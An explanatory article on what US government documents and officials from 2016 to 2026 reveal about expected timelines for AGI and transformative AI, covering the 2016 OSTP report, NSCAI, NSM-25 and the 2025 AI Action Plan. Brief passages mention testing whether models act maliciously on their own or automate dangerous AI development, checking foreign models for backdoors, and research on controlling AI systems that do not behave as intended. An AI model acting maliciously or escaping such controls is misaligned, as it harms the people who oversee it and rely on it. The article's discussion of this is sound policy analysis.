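# United States Government Expectations About the Arrival of Transformative AI

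## Who speaks for Washington, and what counts as an expectation

In 2016 the White House published its view that AI as capable as a person was at least decades away. Since 2024, presidents, agencies and members of Congress have produced directives, bills, export rules and budgets for AI, and some officials have publicly discussed when it will match or surpass humans. Their expectations affect how much they spend, which chips they let American companies sell abroad, and what they tell workers and allies to prepare for. But "Washington" is many people with different jobs, and few of them have given a date in writing. Most of the evidence is indirect, so it helps to first define the terms and decide whose statements count.

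### What is supposed to arrive

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Computer scientists took up the term in the late 1990s and early 2000s out of frustration with a field that had narrowed to single tasks such as chess, as Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute recounts in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* Superintelligence is AI far beyond the best humans in nearly every field. (In capitals, "Super Intelligence" is only the federal executive branch's name for all AI since 29 September 2026, part of what Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, described as an attempt by President Trump to rebrand AI with an existing term of art.)

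Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did, whether or not it can do everything a person can. It could come before AGI or well after it. Software that automated most laboratory research might transform an economy while failing at tasks any teenager can do. An AGI might also exist for years before factories, hospitals and armies had reorganised around it.

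A predicted date for AGI means little unless the speaker says what AGI would be able to do. An official who tells a Senate committee that AGI will be here by 2030 could be using any of several definitions. Researchers at the AI Now Institute, who are critical of the large AI companies, point to a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defines AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. Under that definition the official is predicting profits, and a very good coding assistant might be enough to make the prediction true. Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and some thirty co-authors require the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, a definition that Marcus, in *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, calls extremely close to one he proposed earlier. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, as MeriTalk reported, wanted systems that would "usurp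 the sharpest human minds at every task". Someone whose view of where the technology is going never changed could sincerely answer 2028 for the first definition, 2032 for the second and 2045 for the third.

### Whose word commits the country

The President can commit the executive branch through executive orders and national security memoranda, which bind the departments under him. A successor can withdraw them, and they cannot authorize spending that Congress has not appropriated. The President discusses foreign and defence policy with his senior officials in the National Security Council (NSC). Its staff draft security directives and coordinate the departments that carry them out, so a belief held by a few people on that staff can become an instruction to the Pentagon.

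The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) has much less power. Congress established it in 1976 to advise the President on science policy and the parts of the budget that involve science. Its director also manages the National Science and Technology Council, through which the departments coordinate their research. OSTP can set out a detailed view of AI, but it can't oblige any agency to act on that view.

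The Commerce Department regulates companies directly through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls. A BIS rule legally binds any firm that wants to sell a controlled chip abroad. The Pentagon commits money and people by signing contracts, running research programmes and fielding systems. The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) does not commit anyone to action, but oversees the intelligence agencies' joint assessments. Forecasting is part of those agencies' job, so a date from them for the arrival of transformative AI would deserve more weight than the same date in a speech.

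Congress can bind all of these bodies by statute and through its control of money. Until a bill becomes law, it is evidence of little beyond its sponsors' views. Even a law about "artificial intelligence" may have nothing to do with AGI. The definition that Congress wrote into the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019 has five alternative parts, one of which covers any set of techniques, including machine learning, designed to approximate a cognitive task. That could include ordinary software for sorting photographs.

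Advisory commissions have the least formal power. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) through the same act, and in the *Preface* to NSCAI's 2021 final report, the commissioners describe their task as making recommendations to the President and Congress. Congress and the President took up some of their proposals and were free to ignore the rest. Because commissioners can say what they think about AGI without having to budget for it, they say more than a budget office does, but their statements are a weaker guide to what the government will do.

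### Reading a date out of a policy

A timeline is a belief about when AI will reach a specified level of capability, ideally expressed as the probability that it will do so by a given date. A stated expectation is a timeline that officials give in a speech or published document. An implied expectation is a timeline that an outsider infers from a policy that would make little sense without it. Precaution is preparing for early arrival without claiming that it is likely, as homeowners buy fire insurance without expecting a fire.

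Precaution is easy to mistake for an implied expectation, since both can produce the same memo, new office or budget line. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, the opening of NSCAI's final report, Schmidt and Work argued for acting before anyone fully understood the technology. Both someone who thinks AGI is three years away and someone who has no idea when it is coming but doesn't want to be caught unprepared would say that.

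One test helps with all of this: a signal is evidence about timelines only if its author would have spoken or acted differently with another timeline. The test is a special case of Bayes' rule. Write S for the signal, E for the hypothesis that its author expects AGI soon, and L for the hypothesis that the author expects it late or never. Then

odds of E over L after seeing S = odds before × P(S | E) / P(S | L)

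where P(S | E) is the probability of the signal if E is true. If the author would have done the same thing either way, the fraction is 1 and the observer has learned nothing.

Suppose that Congress funds a five-year programme of new power plants. Legislators who expect AGI soon have a reason to vote for it, because AI data centres need a lot of electricity and AGI would presumably need more. Sceptics have reasons that are nearly as good, because new factories and data centres for today's products also need power, and old plants wear out. To use invented numbers, if either group would pass the programme with a probability of 90 percent, an observer who put the odds that Congress expects AGI soon at 1 to 3 before the vote should keep them at 1 to 3 afterwards. The programme's length isn't evidence that Congress expects AGI soon either, since a legislator who expected AGI in two years might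 think the plants would come too late to matter.

Suppose the programme instead paid double for any plant that runs before the end of 2028 and nothing for one that starts later, which would be an unusual way to buy electricity. If believers had a 30 percent chance of passing such a law and sceptics a 10 percent chance, the fraction would be 3 and the odds would move to even. The odds wouldn't move further because the government could have other reasons to hurry, such as an election or a rival country's building programme. In practice, the details of a policy (the deadline, the premium paid for speed, what officials gave up to get it) tend to be more informative about timelines than its subject.

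A stated expectation is what officials chose to tell the public, and it can differ from what they think. An official who wants a larger budget has a motive to name an early date, and one who wants calm has a motive to name a late date. The White House's 2016 report remarked that many people compare the promise of AI to the impact of advances in mobile computing. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, posted on a University of Wisconsin website, Bill Hibbard (2016) thought the better comparison was the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that OSTP staff knew they were underestimating AI and did so to avoid alarming the public, though this is a guess about their motive.

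### The starting point: 2016 and 2021

The report that annoyed Hibbard is the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which the Obama White House released in October 2016. Its definition of "General AI" is close to the one above: a hypothetical future system whose apparently intelligent behaviour is at least as advanced as a person's across the full range of cognitive tasks. The council's Committee on Technology agreed with what it called the current consensus of private-sector experts that General AI "will not be achieved for at least decades". In the cover letter, John Holdren, the director of OSTP, and Megan Smith, the U.S. Chief Technology Officer, wrote that broadly applicable machine intelligence at or above the human level was "very unlikely" in the next 20 years (to October 2036).

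This is about as clear as stated expectations get, and it had broad backing. Twenty departments and agencies had representatives on the subcommittee that developed the report, including the Department of Defense, the CIA, the National Security Agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, as did the National Security Council. They may not all have thought hard about AGI, but none of them kept the sentence out of the report.

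The paper's reasons were partly technical. Decades of attempts to extend narrow systems into general ones had made little headway, and researchers said there was "no clear path toward General AI". The paper also cited past predictions as a reason to distrust optimistic ones. Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay humans at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. A review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012 had found that most put General AI within the next 20 years.

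Experts agreed less than the word "consensus" suggests. In a footnote, the National Science and Technology Council gave the range of expert opinion as 2030 to centuries from now. It also cited a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in which half of the AI researchers who answered thought human-level General AI at least 50 percent likely by 2040. That is hard to reconcile with the cover letter. If "very unlikely" means 10 percent or less by late 2036, a typical respondent who agreed with the letter would have had to assign about 40 percentage points of probability to the following four years or so. The White House was more sceptical than the survey's respondents. It fairly called their predictions highly uncertain, but the same uncertainty applies to "at least decades".

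*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* says that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have little impact on current policy, because the near-term policies the government should adopt if the fears are justified are "almost exactly the same policies" as if they are not. If that is right, the Obama administration's AI policy is poor evidence of its timelines, since it would have done nearly the same things with different ones. Only its explicit statement tells us much about when it expected such AI to arrive.

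Although the government expected no General AI for decades, it took some modest precautions. The committee recommended research on longer-term capabilities and on how to manage the challenges they might bring. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of highly capable AI, welcomed this as very promising in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). The committee also asked the interagency subcommittee to watch for milestones that might foreshadow General AI and report on them regularly to senior officials, and it asked industry to tell the government if any looked likely soon. One such milestone was transfer learning, in which a model that had learned to translate English into Spanish might then learn Chinese-to-French translation, or Russian poetry, much more quickly. Such monitoring takes little effort and makes sense for people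 who think they are probably right about a long timeline but want to know early if they are wrong.

NSCAI returned to the question in 2021, with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as chair and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, as vice chair. In a January draft of their final report, the commissioners described AGI as the goal of extending AI beyond narrow areas of expertise. They expected it to have an enormous economic, social and security impact if anyone achieved it. They wrote that breakthroughs were "decades away and in no way guaranteed", but that the United States should still study and work towards systems with more human-like capabilities. *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, a chapter of the final report, said that AI had so far shown deep but narrow abilities, fundamentally different from those of humans, and that even the most capable systems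 lacked common-sense reasoning.

In the same chapter, the commissioners wrote that five years earlier, few people would have predicted the recent breakthroughs in language, which had produced systems whose text was almost indistinguishable from human prose. That was 2016, roughly when the White House was finishing its report. The commissioners knew that progress had been faster than experts expected, yet they still wrote "decades away" in their January draft. Such a surprise is a reason to widen one's range of dates in both directions, and "decades away" leaves room only for later ones. One can still defend the estimate, since fluent text is not common sense and early successes had misled forecasters before.

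NSCAI's urgency was about adopting AI that already existed or was close at hand. According to Digital Watch's *US National Security Commission on AI releases final report*, the commissioners proposed a strategy to get the country "AI-ready by 2025". In the January draft, which put general AI decades off, NSCAI also called for White House leadership of a technology competition with China, federal investment to protect the American lead in hardware, and targeted export controls. All of these have since become familiar parts of American AI policy. Because NSCAI recommended them while expecting no AGI for decades, a later administration's decision to adopt one is, by itself, weak evidence that anyone's timeline has shortened.

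## The 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI

On 24 October 2024, twelve days before a presidential election, President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), the country's first strategy for using AI in national security and managing its risks. His October 2023 executive order on AI had called for the memorandum, and his staff spent about a year on it. Less than four years had passed since NSCAI's "decades away" estimate, and in that time chatbots that could write essays and computer programs had appeared.

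The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25, 2024) does not estimate when AI will reach any level of capability. It does not use the terms "AGI", "superintelligence" or "human-level", or any equivalent. The closest term is "frontier AI model", defined as a general-purpose system near the cutting edge of performance on widely accepted benchmarks or similar assessments. GPT-4 met that definition in 2023, and an AGI would meet it too. Biden could therefore give orders that would still apply to whatever companies built next, without the government having to agree on what that would be.

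### The wording on pace

NSM-25 often refers to speed. It calls AI an "era-defining technology" whose frontier "is moving quickly", and mentions "the rapid rate of ongoing technological change". It urges the government to act with "responsible speed", warns that competitors "may soon" spend sums that American developers could not match unaided, and asks for tests of "current and near-future AI systems". These phrases describe how fast AI is changing but do not predict how advanced it will be by any given year. The memorandum's longest time horizon is a requirement that several departments report on their progress every year for at least five years, which would have taken them to about 2030.

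The memorandum bases its case for urgency on a "paradigm shift" within AI. Until the early 2020s, an agency that wanted AI usually needed a separate tool for each job, such as one system to recognise faces and another to recognise voices. A large language model is a single system, trained at great expense, that can do many jobs. Private companies had built these models mostly outside government, so agencies would have to work with those companies. Training the models took unprecedented concentrations of computing power, which made chips and electricity matters of national security. Agencies could also share one general system instead of each buying its own, if they reorganised to do so. The memorandum told the government to "urgently consider" how the current paradigm could transform its work, which would have been good advice even without further progress in AI.

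NSM-25 says that nobody can predict technological change with certainty, but that the factors behind recent AI progress "show little sign of abating". It lists four: better algorithms, more efficient hardware, industry's growing willingness to invest, and larger sets of training data. It adds that AI under the current paradigm "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose". This passage is the closest NSM-25 comes to stating an expectation, and it is decent evidence that the White House leaned against an early plateau. But it fits an expectation of AGI in 2045 as well as one of AGI in 2028.

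### What officials said at the launch

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented NSM-25 that morning at the National Defense University in Washington. He said AI differed from earlier technologies in its speed, the uncertainty about where it was going, and the leading role of private companies.

He illustrated the speed with proteins, whose folded shapes biologists need to know to understand how they interact with other molecules. By 2018, scientists had worked out about 150,000 structures, sometimes after years of work on a single one. By 2022, Google DeepMind had released predicted structures for hundreds of millions. He asked the audience to imagine the same pace in nuclear physics, rocketry or stealth, and said that a given AI application could look fundamentally different in six weeks. The comparison is slightly generous to AI, because a predicted structure isn't a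 measured one and a breakthrough in one part of biology may not carry over to logistics. But it shows that he had sudden jumps in mind as well as steady improvement.

Sullivan said he had spent four years asking scientists, entrepreneurs and the heads of AI companies where AI was going, and their answers diverged. Some thought that capabilities would keep growing exponentially and building on themselves, and that this could happen "well within this decade". If so, the country could be on the verge of one of the most significant technological shifts in human history, which sounds more like transformative AI than AGI. Others thought that progress had levelled off or soon would, and that putting existing capabilities to use would matter most for the foreseeable future. Sullivan called this much uncertainty unprecedented and did not say which camp he found more convincing. He said his job was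 to have the government ready for "every scenario along the spectrum", and he mentioned 2025, 2027 and 2030 as years to prepare for.

This is precaution, stated about as plainly as an official can state it, but it still says something about expectations. Eight years after the White House had called human-level AI very unlikely within 20 years, the national security adviser told an audience of officers and intelligence professionals to prepare for a historic shift before 2030. He would probably not have done that if he gave it one chance in a thousand. He may have given it 10 percent or 60 percent, and the speech fits both. (Ben Buchanan, the White House's adviser on AI at the time, said more about the team's own views after he left office.)

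At either end of the spectrum, Sullivan worried that the United States could lose its lead. He said the lead was "not guaranteed" and that a rival with worse models could still gain the advantage by putting them to military use sooner. He also warned of strategic surprise and of the erosion of American advantages in space and undersea operations built over decades. None of these risks requires AGI, and the danger from a rival that deploys faster would be greatest if models stopped improving.

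Other White House statements worded the timing differently. The fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024) said the fundamental premise of NSM-25 was that advances at the frontier would have significant implications for national security and foreign policy "in the near future". In a statement the White House published that day, Lael Brainard, the President's national economic adviser, gave almost the same premise without the time. She did write that leadership in the most advanced models would be vital to national security "in coming years", and that she wanted rapid growth of AI infrastructure "over the next several years". On a White House press call the day before, an anonymous senior official said frontier AI was "poised to shape" geopolitical, military and intelligence competition, but gave no date.

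Officials who had agreed on a timeline would probably have described it more consistently. Predicting "significant implications" in the near future was also safe, because Sullivan said AI was already changing logistics, intelligence analysis and the search for software vulnerabilities. Officials sounded least excited on the press call. When a reporter from Defense One asked about the tendency of commercial AI tools to make things up, an official replied that the government was, at this stage, trying to start pilots and experiments. The other reporters asked about autonomous weapons, voluntary safety commitments and export controls, but not about when the officials expected AI to match people.

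### What Biden ordered, and by when

Most of NSM-25 consists of instructions to agencies, many with a deadline counted in days from 24 October 2024. The main deadlines, converted to calendar dates, are as follows.

| Due | Task |
|---|---|
| 23 November 2024 (30 days) | The Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) set up a working group on buying AI |
| 8 December 2024 (45 days) | The chief AI officers of eleven agencies form a coordination group |
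| 22 January 2025 (90 days) | NSC staff and ODNI review intelligence priorities for threats to American AI; the national security adviser convenes agencies on faster visas |
| 21 February 2025 (120 days) | The National Security Agency develops classified tests for offensive cyber abilities; the Energy Department seeks the same for nuclear and radiological risks |
| 22 April 2025 (180 days) | The AI Safety Institute pursues tests of at least two frontier models before release; the Energy Department completes first evaluations of a frontier model; ODNI lists weak points in the AI supply chain |
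| 22 May 2025 (210 days) | The working group on buying AI recommends changes to procurement rules |
| 21 July 2025 (270 days) | The AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department send the President their first annual findings |
| 17 April 2026 (540 days) | OSTP and others issue guidance on computational biology and chemistry research |

Only the tasks due in 2024 fell within Biden's term. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out in the center's *Noteworthy* (2024) that every deadline after 20 January 2025 depended on the next administration. Presidents also tend to set deadlines in round numbers of days, whatever the subject, so what the tasks required is a better guide to what the White House expected than when they were due.

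The AI Safety Institute, an office within the Commerce Department, was to test models that companies volunteered. It would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, act maliciously on its own, or automate the development of other models with these abilities. The Energy Department, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, had 30 days from receiving a model at a suitable classification level to complete its first evaluations. Most of this work makes sense even if AGI does not arrive early, because a model that helps a chemist past one difficult step is dangerous long before it can do everything a person can.

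The check on automating the development of other models is more relevant to expectations about timing. AI that builds better AI is one of the main routes by which people expect progress to accelerate, and someone who was sure that AGI was decades off would have had less reason to test for this ability in early 2025. But precaution explains the check well enough, since it was one item in a list, took little effort to add, and the drafters limited it to models with dangerous abilities.

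The institute also lacked significant funding and staff, even though Biden gave it full or partial responsibility for eight deliverables within a year, according to Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Only Congress could supply the money, so the lack of funding does not show that nobody in the White House expected dangerous AI soon.

Biden ordered better protection for the chip supply chain and for "critical technical artifacts", meaning information that would make a model much cheaper to copy, chiefly its weights, the numbers that determine its responses. The government committee that reviews foreign investments was to consider whether a deal would give foreigners access to training techniques. Bill Drexel of CNAS noted that frontier models take enormous amounts of time, energy and capital to build but are easy to store, transport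 and steal. That is reason enough to guard any expensive model, but people who thought the next few models would decide the balance of power would presumably want much more, such as guarded facilities and security clearances for laboratory staff. In the public text, Biden ordered reviews and a list of weak points. The fact sheet adds warnings to companies and a top-tier priority for intelligence collection on attempts to steal from them.

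NSM-25 is vague about power and data centres. It directed the office of the White House Chief of Staff to coordinate faster permits for data centres, power plants and transmission lines, but set no deadline. In his speech, Sullivan said the country would risk falling behind unless it added "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts" of clean power in the next few years. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, by Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares this with the country's total generating capacity of 1,250 gigawatts. It estimates that, at the higher end of Sullivan's range, AI might account for as much as a quarter of American electricity consumption.

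This policy depends more on expectations about AI than any other policy in NSM-25 does. The chatbots of 2024 did not need hundreds of gigawatts. That much power is worth having only if ever larger models remain worth training or demand for AI keeps multiplying, so a person who expected a plateau by 2026 would not have wanted to build it. But a person could expect continued growth without expecting AGI within a few years, and "tens or even hundreds" of gigawatts is consistent with either expectation.

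Under the memorandum, the State Department, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security were to use all available legal authorities to bring foreign AI experts into the country quickly. Constanza Vidal Bustamante of CNAS took the emphasis on foreigners as a sign of urgency, since training a skilled domestic workforce takes a long time. The inference is reasonable but supports only limited conclusions. Officials would have had reason to prefer visas to better schools if they expected the competition with China to be settled within ten years, or simply because the President can speed up visa processing himself, while states and localities mostly control schools.

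Biden told defence and intelligence agencies to acquire and use the most powerful models, and to change their hiring and purchasing rules accordingly. Paul Scharre of CNAS gave the best argument for hurrying, and it holds with or without AGI. If American laboratories are only 18 to 24 months ahead of their Chinese competitors while the Pentagon is 5 to 10 years behind the private sector in adopting AI, the American lead is worth little. On those figures, the Pentagon would be using technology at least three years behind what Chinese laboratories could build.

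### How three think tanks read it

CSIS, CNAS and CSET all published commentary soon after the memorandum's release and disagreed about how strong the White House's claims about frontier AI were.

Allen and Goldston at CSIS attached the most importance to NSM-25. They observed that the drafters mostly ignored the AI of 2012 to 2022, such as face recognition, and concentrated on frontier models. Officials told them that early strategy documents on nuclear weapons and space had directly inspired it. They compared it with NSC-68, the 1950 paper that recommended a massive build-up of nuclear and conventional arms against the Soviet Union, but admitted that the analogy is imperfect because Biden proposed no such build-up. They also thought NSM-25 revealed the mostly unstated reason for the October 2022 controls on chip exports to China, namely the strategic importance of frontier AI. If they are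 right, some officials had high expectations of general-purpose AI before ChatGPT came out. But NSM-25 appeared two years after the controls, so the reason it suggests may not be the one officials had in mind in 2022.

Caleb Withers of CNAS focused on the passage about the drivers of progress. He thought the trends could likely continue long enough for companies to train models with at least 10,000 times the computing power of GPT-4 by 2030, or slightly less than a fourfold increase every year from 2023. In his view, the White House had recognised that it would be reckless not to prepare for dramatic advances, even where current models were underwhelming. The 10,000 figure is his own and is not in NSM-25. Computing power doesn't translate into capability at a known rate, so an official could have accepted his figure and still held almost any view about AGI.

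Sam Bresnick of CSET was more sceptical. He complained that the memorandum did not specify any military applications that the most advanced models would make possible. He considered uses in decision-making and logistics clear enough in principle but largely unproven, and noted that the memorandum left out the smaller models that could run on drones. The lack of specific applications for frontier models is a serious gap if officials expected those models to stay roughly as they were in 2024. It is less surprising if they expected something close to AGI, since the uses of a system that can do nearly anything would be hard to list. Bresnick based his judgement on what frontier models had shown so far, while Withers considered what they might become. Nobody at the three think tanks claimed that the White House had a date in mind.

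Outside commentators were all working from the public text of NSM-25, which also has a classified annex with further tasks for the agencies. In the public part, the drafters said only that the annex covers additional sensitive issues, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI. An official on the White House call said that it primarily addresses adversary threats. Planning against Chinese AI requires rough assumptions about what it will be able to do and when. If Biden's staff ever wrote down dates, the annex would be a natural place for them, but it may contain none. The absence of AGI from the public text is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the whole memorandum were public. Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2024), in *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government's Role in AI Development*, reported the American Civil Liberties Union's concern that the reporting rules in the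 unclassified part would also make it hard to know which AI tools the agencies were using.

### What became of it

Biden set a firmer timetable on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. In an executive order that cites NSM-25, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, he told the Defense and Energy Departments to each identify at least three sites on federal land by 28 February, if possible. Private companies would lease the sites, with all permits in place by the end of 2025, and were to have frontier data centres running there by the end of 2027.

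The fixed and fairly tight deadline for the data centres is better evidence of when officials expected powerful AI than anything in the public text of NSM-25. People who expected it only in the 2040s would hardly have minded if the data centres opened in 2030. Biden's stated reason was that competitors were already racing to take the lead, and he expected AI's need for electricity and computing power to surge in the years ahead.

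But Biden also attached conditions. Companies had to match the new data centres with new clean power and meet high labour standards, and the departments were to favour sites where the cancer risk from air pollution was no higher than the national average. The conditions were sensible, but each raised costs or narrowed the choice of land. Biden was in a hurry, but he kept his other goals. An administration convinced that AGI would arrive by 2028, and that everything depended on building it at home, would have been tempted to drop some of these conditions.

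President Trump revoked the October 2023 order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, according to notes to the US Code reproduced by CustomsMobile. Three days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). According to Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), Trump ordered senior officials that month to end all of Biden's measures to regulate advanced AI models. In July 2025 Trump replaced the infrastructure order with his own, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (White House, 2025).

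NSM-25 remained in force until 5 June 2026, when Trump rescinded it and its associated guidance in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), describes NSM-25 as an outdated document that burdened the adoption of AI with ideological mandates and made the military dependent on single vendors. Trump's staff did not claim that Biden's staff had overestimated the speed of AI progress, so the rescission is not evidence that the government had come to expect transformative AI later.

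Trump's memorandum kept much of the substance of Biden's under new names. Trump told the agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly, plan secure computing facilities, help companies protect their technology from theft, and develop standard testing methods. He also ordered a new classified annex, due by 3 September 2026. His memorandum contains nothing about the AI Safety Institute, visas for foreign experts or international norms for AI. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a shift from putting cautious governance first to putting fast adoption first, whereas Klare thought Trump's directives of June 2026 were more cautious than his earlier policy. Biden and Trump disagreed sharply about regulation but gave similar orders on adoption, computing and security, which suggests that a president need not hold any particular view of AGI to give such orders.

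## The 2025 AI Action Plan and the presidential orders of 2026

In January 2025, the first AI order of President Trump's second term gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan for sustaining "America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that July. Three of Trump's advisers signed its introduction: Michael Kratsios, his science adviser; David Sacks, his special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, his national security adviser.

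The plan doesn't say when AI will match people, and it doesn't contain the terms "AGI" or "superintelligence", or any future year. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio described their goals as "for near-term execution" but set no deadline for any of them, whereas Biden's staff had given agencies deadlines in NSM-25.

### The plan's vocabulary

The 2025 AI Action Plan uses "transformative" four times. In a quotation at the front, Trump applies it to technologies "such as artificial intelligence". The other three uses describe applications of AI, hoped-for research breakthroughs and the use of AI in government offices. The word is praise in all four places, and none of the uses indicates how capable the White House thought AI would become.

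The plan's introduction comes closer to stating an expectation. The White House described the potential of AI there as "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance—all at once", and the quotation from Trump adds that breakthroughs in such technologies could "reshape the global balance of power". The White House may not have meant literally that transformative AI is possible, since politicians call many things revolutions and the examples in the introduction (new materials, new drugs, the deciphering of ancient scrolls) are modest by comparison. According to another part of the plan, AI is already designing new materials.

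The White House clearly expected AI to keep improving. It mentioned "increasingly powerful general-purpose models" and the "vastly expanded capabilities AI systems could have in the future", and it thought new breakthroughs might change what is possible as much as large language models had. But the plan has no passage like the one in NSM-25 on why progress showed little sign of slowing. It describes AI as being at an "early stage", and in an executive order of December 2025 the White House still wrote of the "earliest days" of the AI revolution. These phrases are hard to use as evidence of what it expected, because in July, at least, it was arguing that regulation would be premature.

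The plan's main title is *Winning the Race*. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio described a race to have the largest AI ecosystem, rather than a race to AGI, which people who debate the future of AI often treat as the finish line. "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards", they wrote, and will reap broad economic and military benefits. A country that is winning this kind of race in 2026 could be losing it by 2035. They compared it to the space race but didn't name an equivalent of the Moon landing.

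### Testing, control, jobs and power

Four groups of actions in the plan might show what its drafters expected, and roughly when.

The White House wrote that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had replaced Biden's AI Safety Institute at the Commerce Department, was to test frontier models with their developers and look for backdoors in foreign models. The White House also thought that the risks in American models showed what adversaries would have "in the near future", which implies that it thought the American lead was short.

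Biden had also wanted tests of whether a model could act maliciously on its own or automate the development of other dangerous models. The plan's section on testing includes neither. Leaving out the second is slight evidence that the drafters weren't thinking about AI that speeds up its own development, though CAISI could run such tests without an instruction in the plan.

The plan also gives a prominent place to three kinds of research. Interpretability research tries to find out why a model produces a particular answer, control research looks for ways to keep an AI system within limits even if it doesn't behave as its makers intended, and robustness research makes systems harder to trick. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds speculative technology for the Pentagon, was to start a programme on all three with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. People who worry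 about losing control of superhuman AI have asked for this kind of research for years, but the White House justified it on the grounds that commanders can't easily rely on a system in matters of life and death if nobody can predict what it will do. This problem already exists with today's models and would also exist with an AGI.

The plan is least consistent on jobs. In the introduction, its signatories promised that AI would improve Americans' lives "by complementing their work—not replacing it". Taken literally, this is a fairly bold forecast, since an AGI that was cheap enough to run could replace much office work. A few pages later, the White House told the Labor Department to help fund "rapid retraining" for people who lose their jobs to AI, and to test new approaches for entry-level roles whose skill requirements are changing. A new AI Workforce Research Hub would study the labour market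 and carry out "scenario planning for a range of potential AI impact levels". This resembles Jake Sullivan's "every scenario along the spectrum" from the previous autumn, although the White House did not say how severe the worst scenario was. The retraining money would come from existing discretionary funds, so officials did not ask Congress for a programme big enough to handle mass unemployment.

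Trump's plan calls for data centres and power supplies to be built quickly, but it does not say how much capacity is needed or by when. Biden had set a 2027 deadline for data centres on federal land, and Sullivan had given an estimate in gigawatts. The plan says American permitting rules make it almost impossible to build "with the speed that is required", and proposes exempting many data centres from environmental review, opening federal land to them, and keeping old power plants running. Its measures also suit very different timescales. Keeping an old plant open helps within months, while nuclear fusion, which the plan also encourages, might not supply useful power for decades.

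### Did the White House expect an ordinary technology?

The AI Action Plan can be read as the work of people who expected AI to be very important in the way electricity or the internet was, with benefits that arrive as businesses learn to use it, or of people who were preparing for something much bigger and preferred not to say so.

The first interpretation has a good deal of support in the text. The White House wrote that the bottleneck to harnessing AI's full potential is not necessarily the models but "the limited and slow adoption of AI", especially in large organisations. Sullivan had heard much the same from the experts who thought progress was levelling off. The White House also wrote that AI will need new infrastructure "like most general-purpose technologies of the past". It argued that AI's predictions are of little use to scientists who cannot run more experiments, which is a reason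 to expect gradual gains even from very good models. And it wanted to interest middle-school pupils in the jobs that AI infrastructure depends on, such as electrician and heating and cooling technician. A 12-year-old in 2025 would reach 18 in 2031. (This last point is weaker than it looks, because manual work may be the last thing AI takes over.)

The plan's support for open-weight models may be the strongest evidence for this interpretation. Anyone, including Chinese laboratories and criminals, can download and modify an open-weight model, and the company that released it can't take it back. The White House wanted to encourage such releases because it thought they helped start-ups and researchers and could spread American standards abroad. Someone who expected models to be close to AGI within two or three years, and thought that whoever had them would dominate the world, would have found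 it hard to support giving them away. Officials who expected AGI soon might still have supported the plan, since it leaves the decision to each developer and they could change the policy when models became more dangerous. But the plan doesn't make its support depend on how dangerous models become.

The tests for weapons risks and the research on control support the second interpretation. So do the high-security data centres that the White House wanted for military and intelligence work, which were to withstand attacks by the most capable foreign governments. The Pentagon was to arrange priority access to computing power in a national emergency, and intelligence agencies were to collect information on foreign frontier AI projects. The introduction also includes a promise to watch for "emerging and unforeseen risks" with "constant vigilance". All of this would be useful if AGI came early, but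 an administration that expected only better versions of the models of 2025 would have wanted most of it too. The data centres, for example, are for running AI on secret material, which governments have always guarded.

The plan's omission of AGI is weak evidence that the White House did not expect it soon. Suppose, again using invented numbers, that a White House expecting AGI within a few years would leave it out of a plan like this 60 percent of the time, perhaps to avoid alarming workers, and that one without that expectation would leave it out 90 percent of the time. An observer who initially saw a 25 percent chance that the White House expected AGI soon should then lower that estimate to about 18 percent.

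The ordinary interpretation therefore fits the published plan somewhat better. But the people behind the plan may not all have had the same expectation. Three officials with different jobs signed the introduction, and many agencies would have to carry out the actions. Because the text gives no date, people with different dates in mind can all support it.

### The June 2026 order on cyber capabilities

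On 2 June 2026, three days before he rescinded NSM-25, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), says the order was meant to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the United States ahead in AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order frames AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack.

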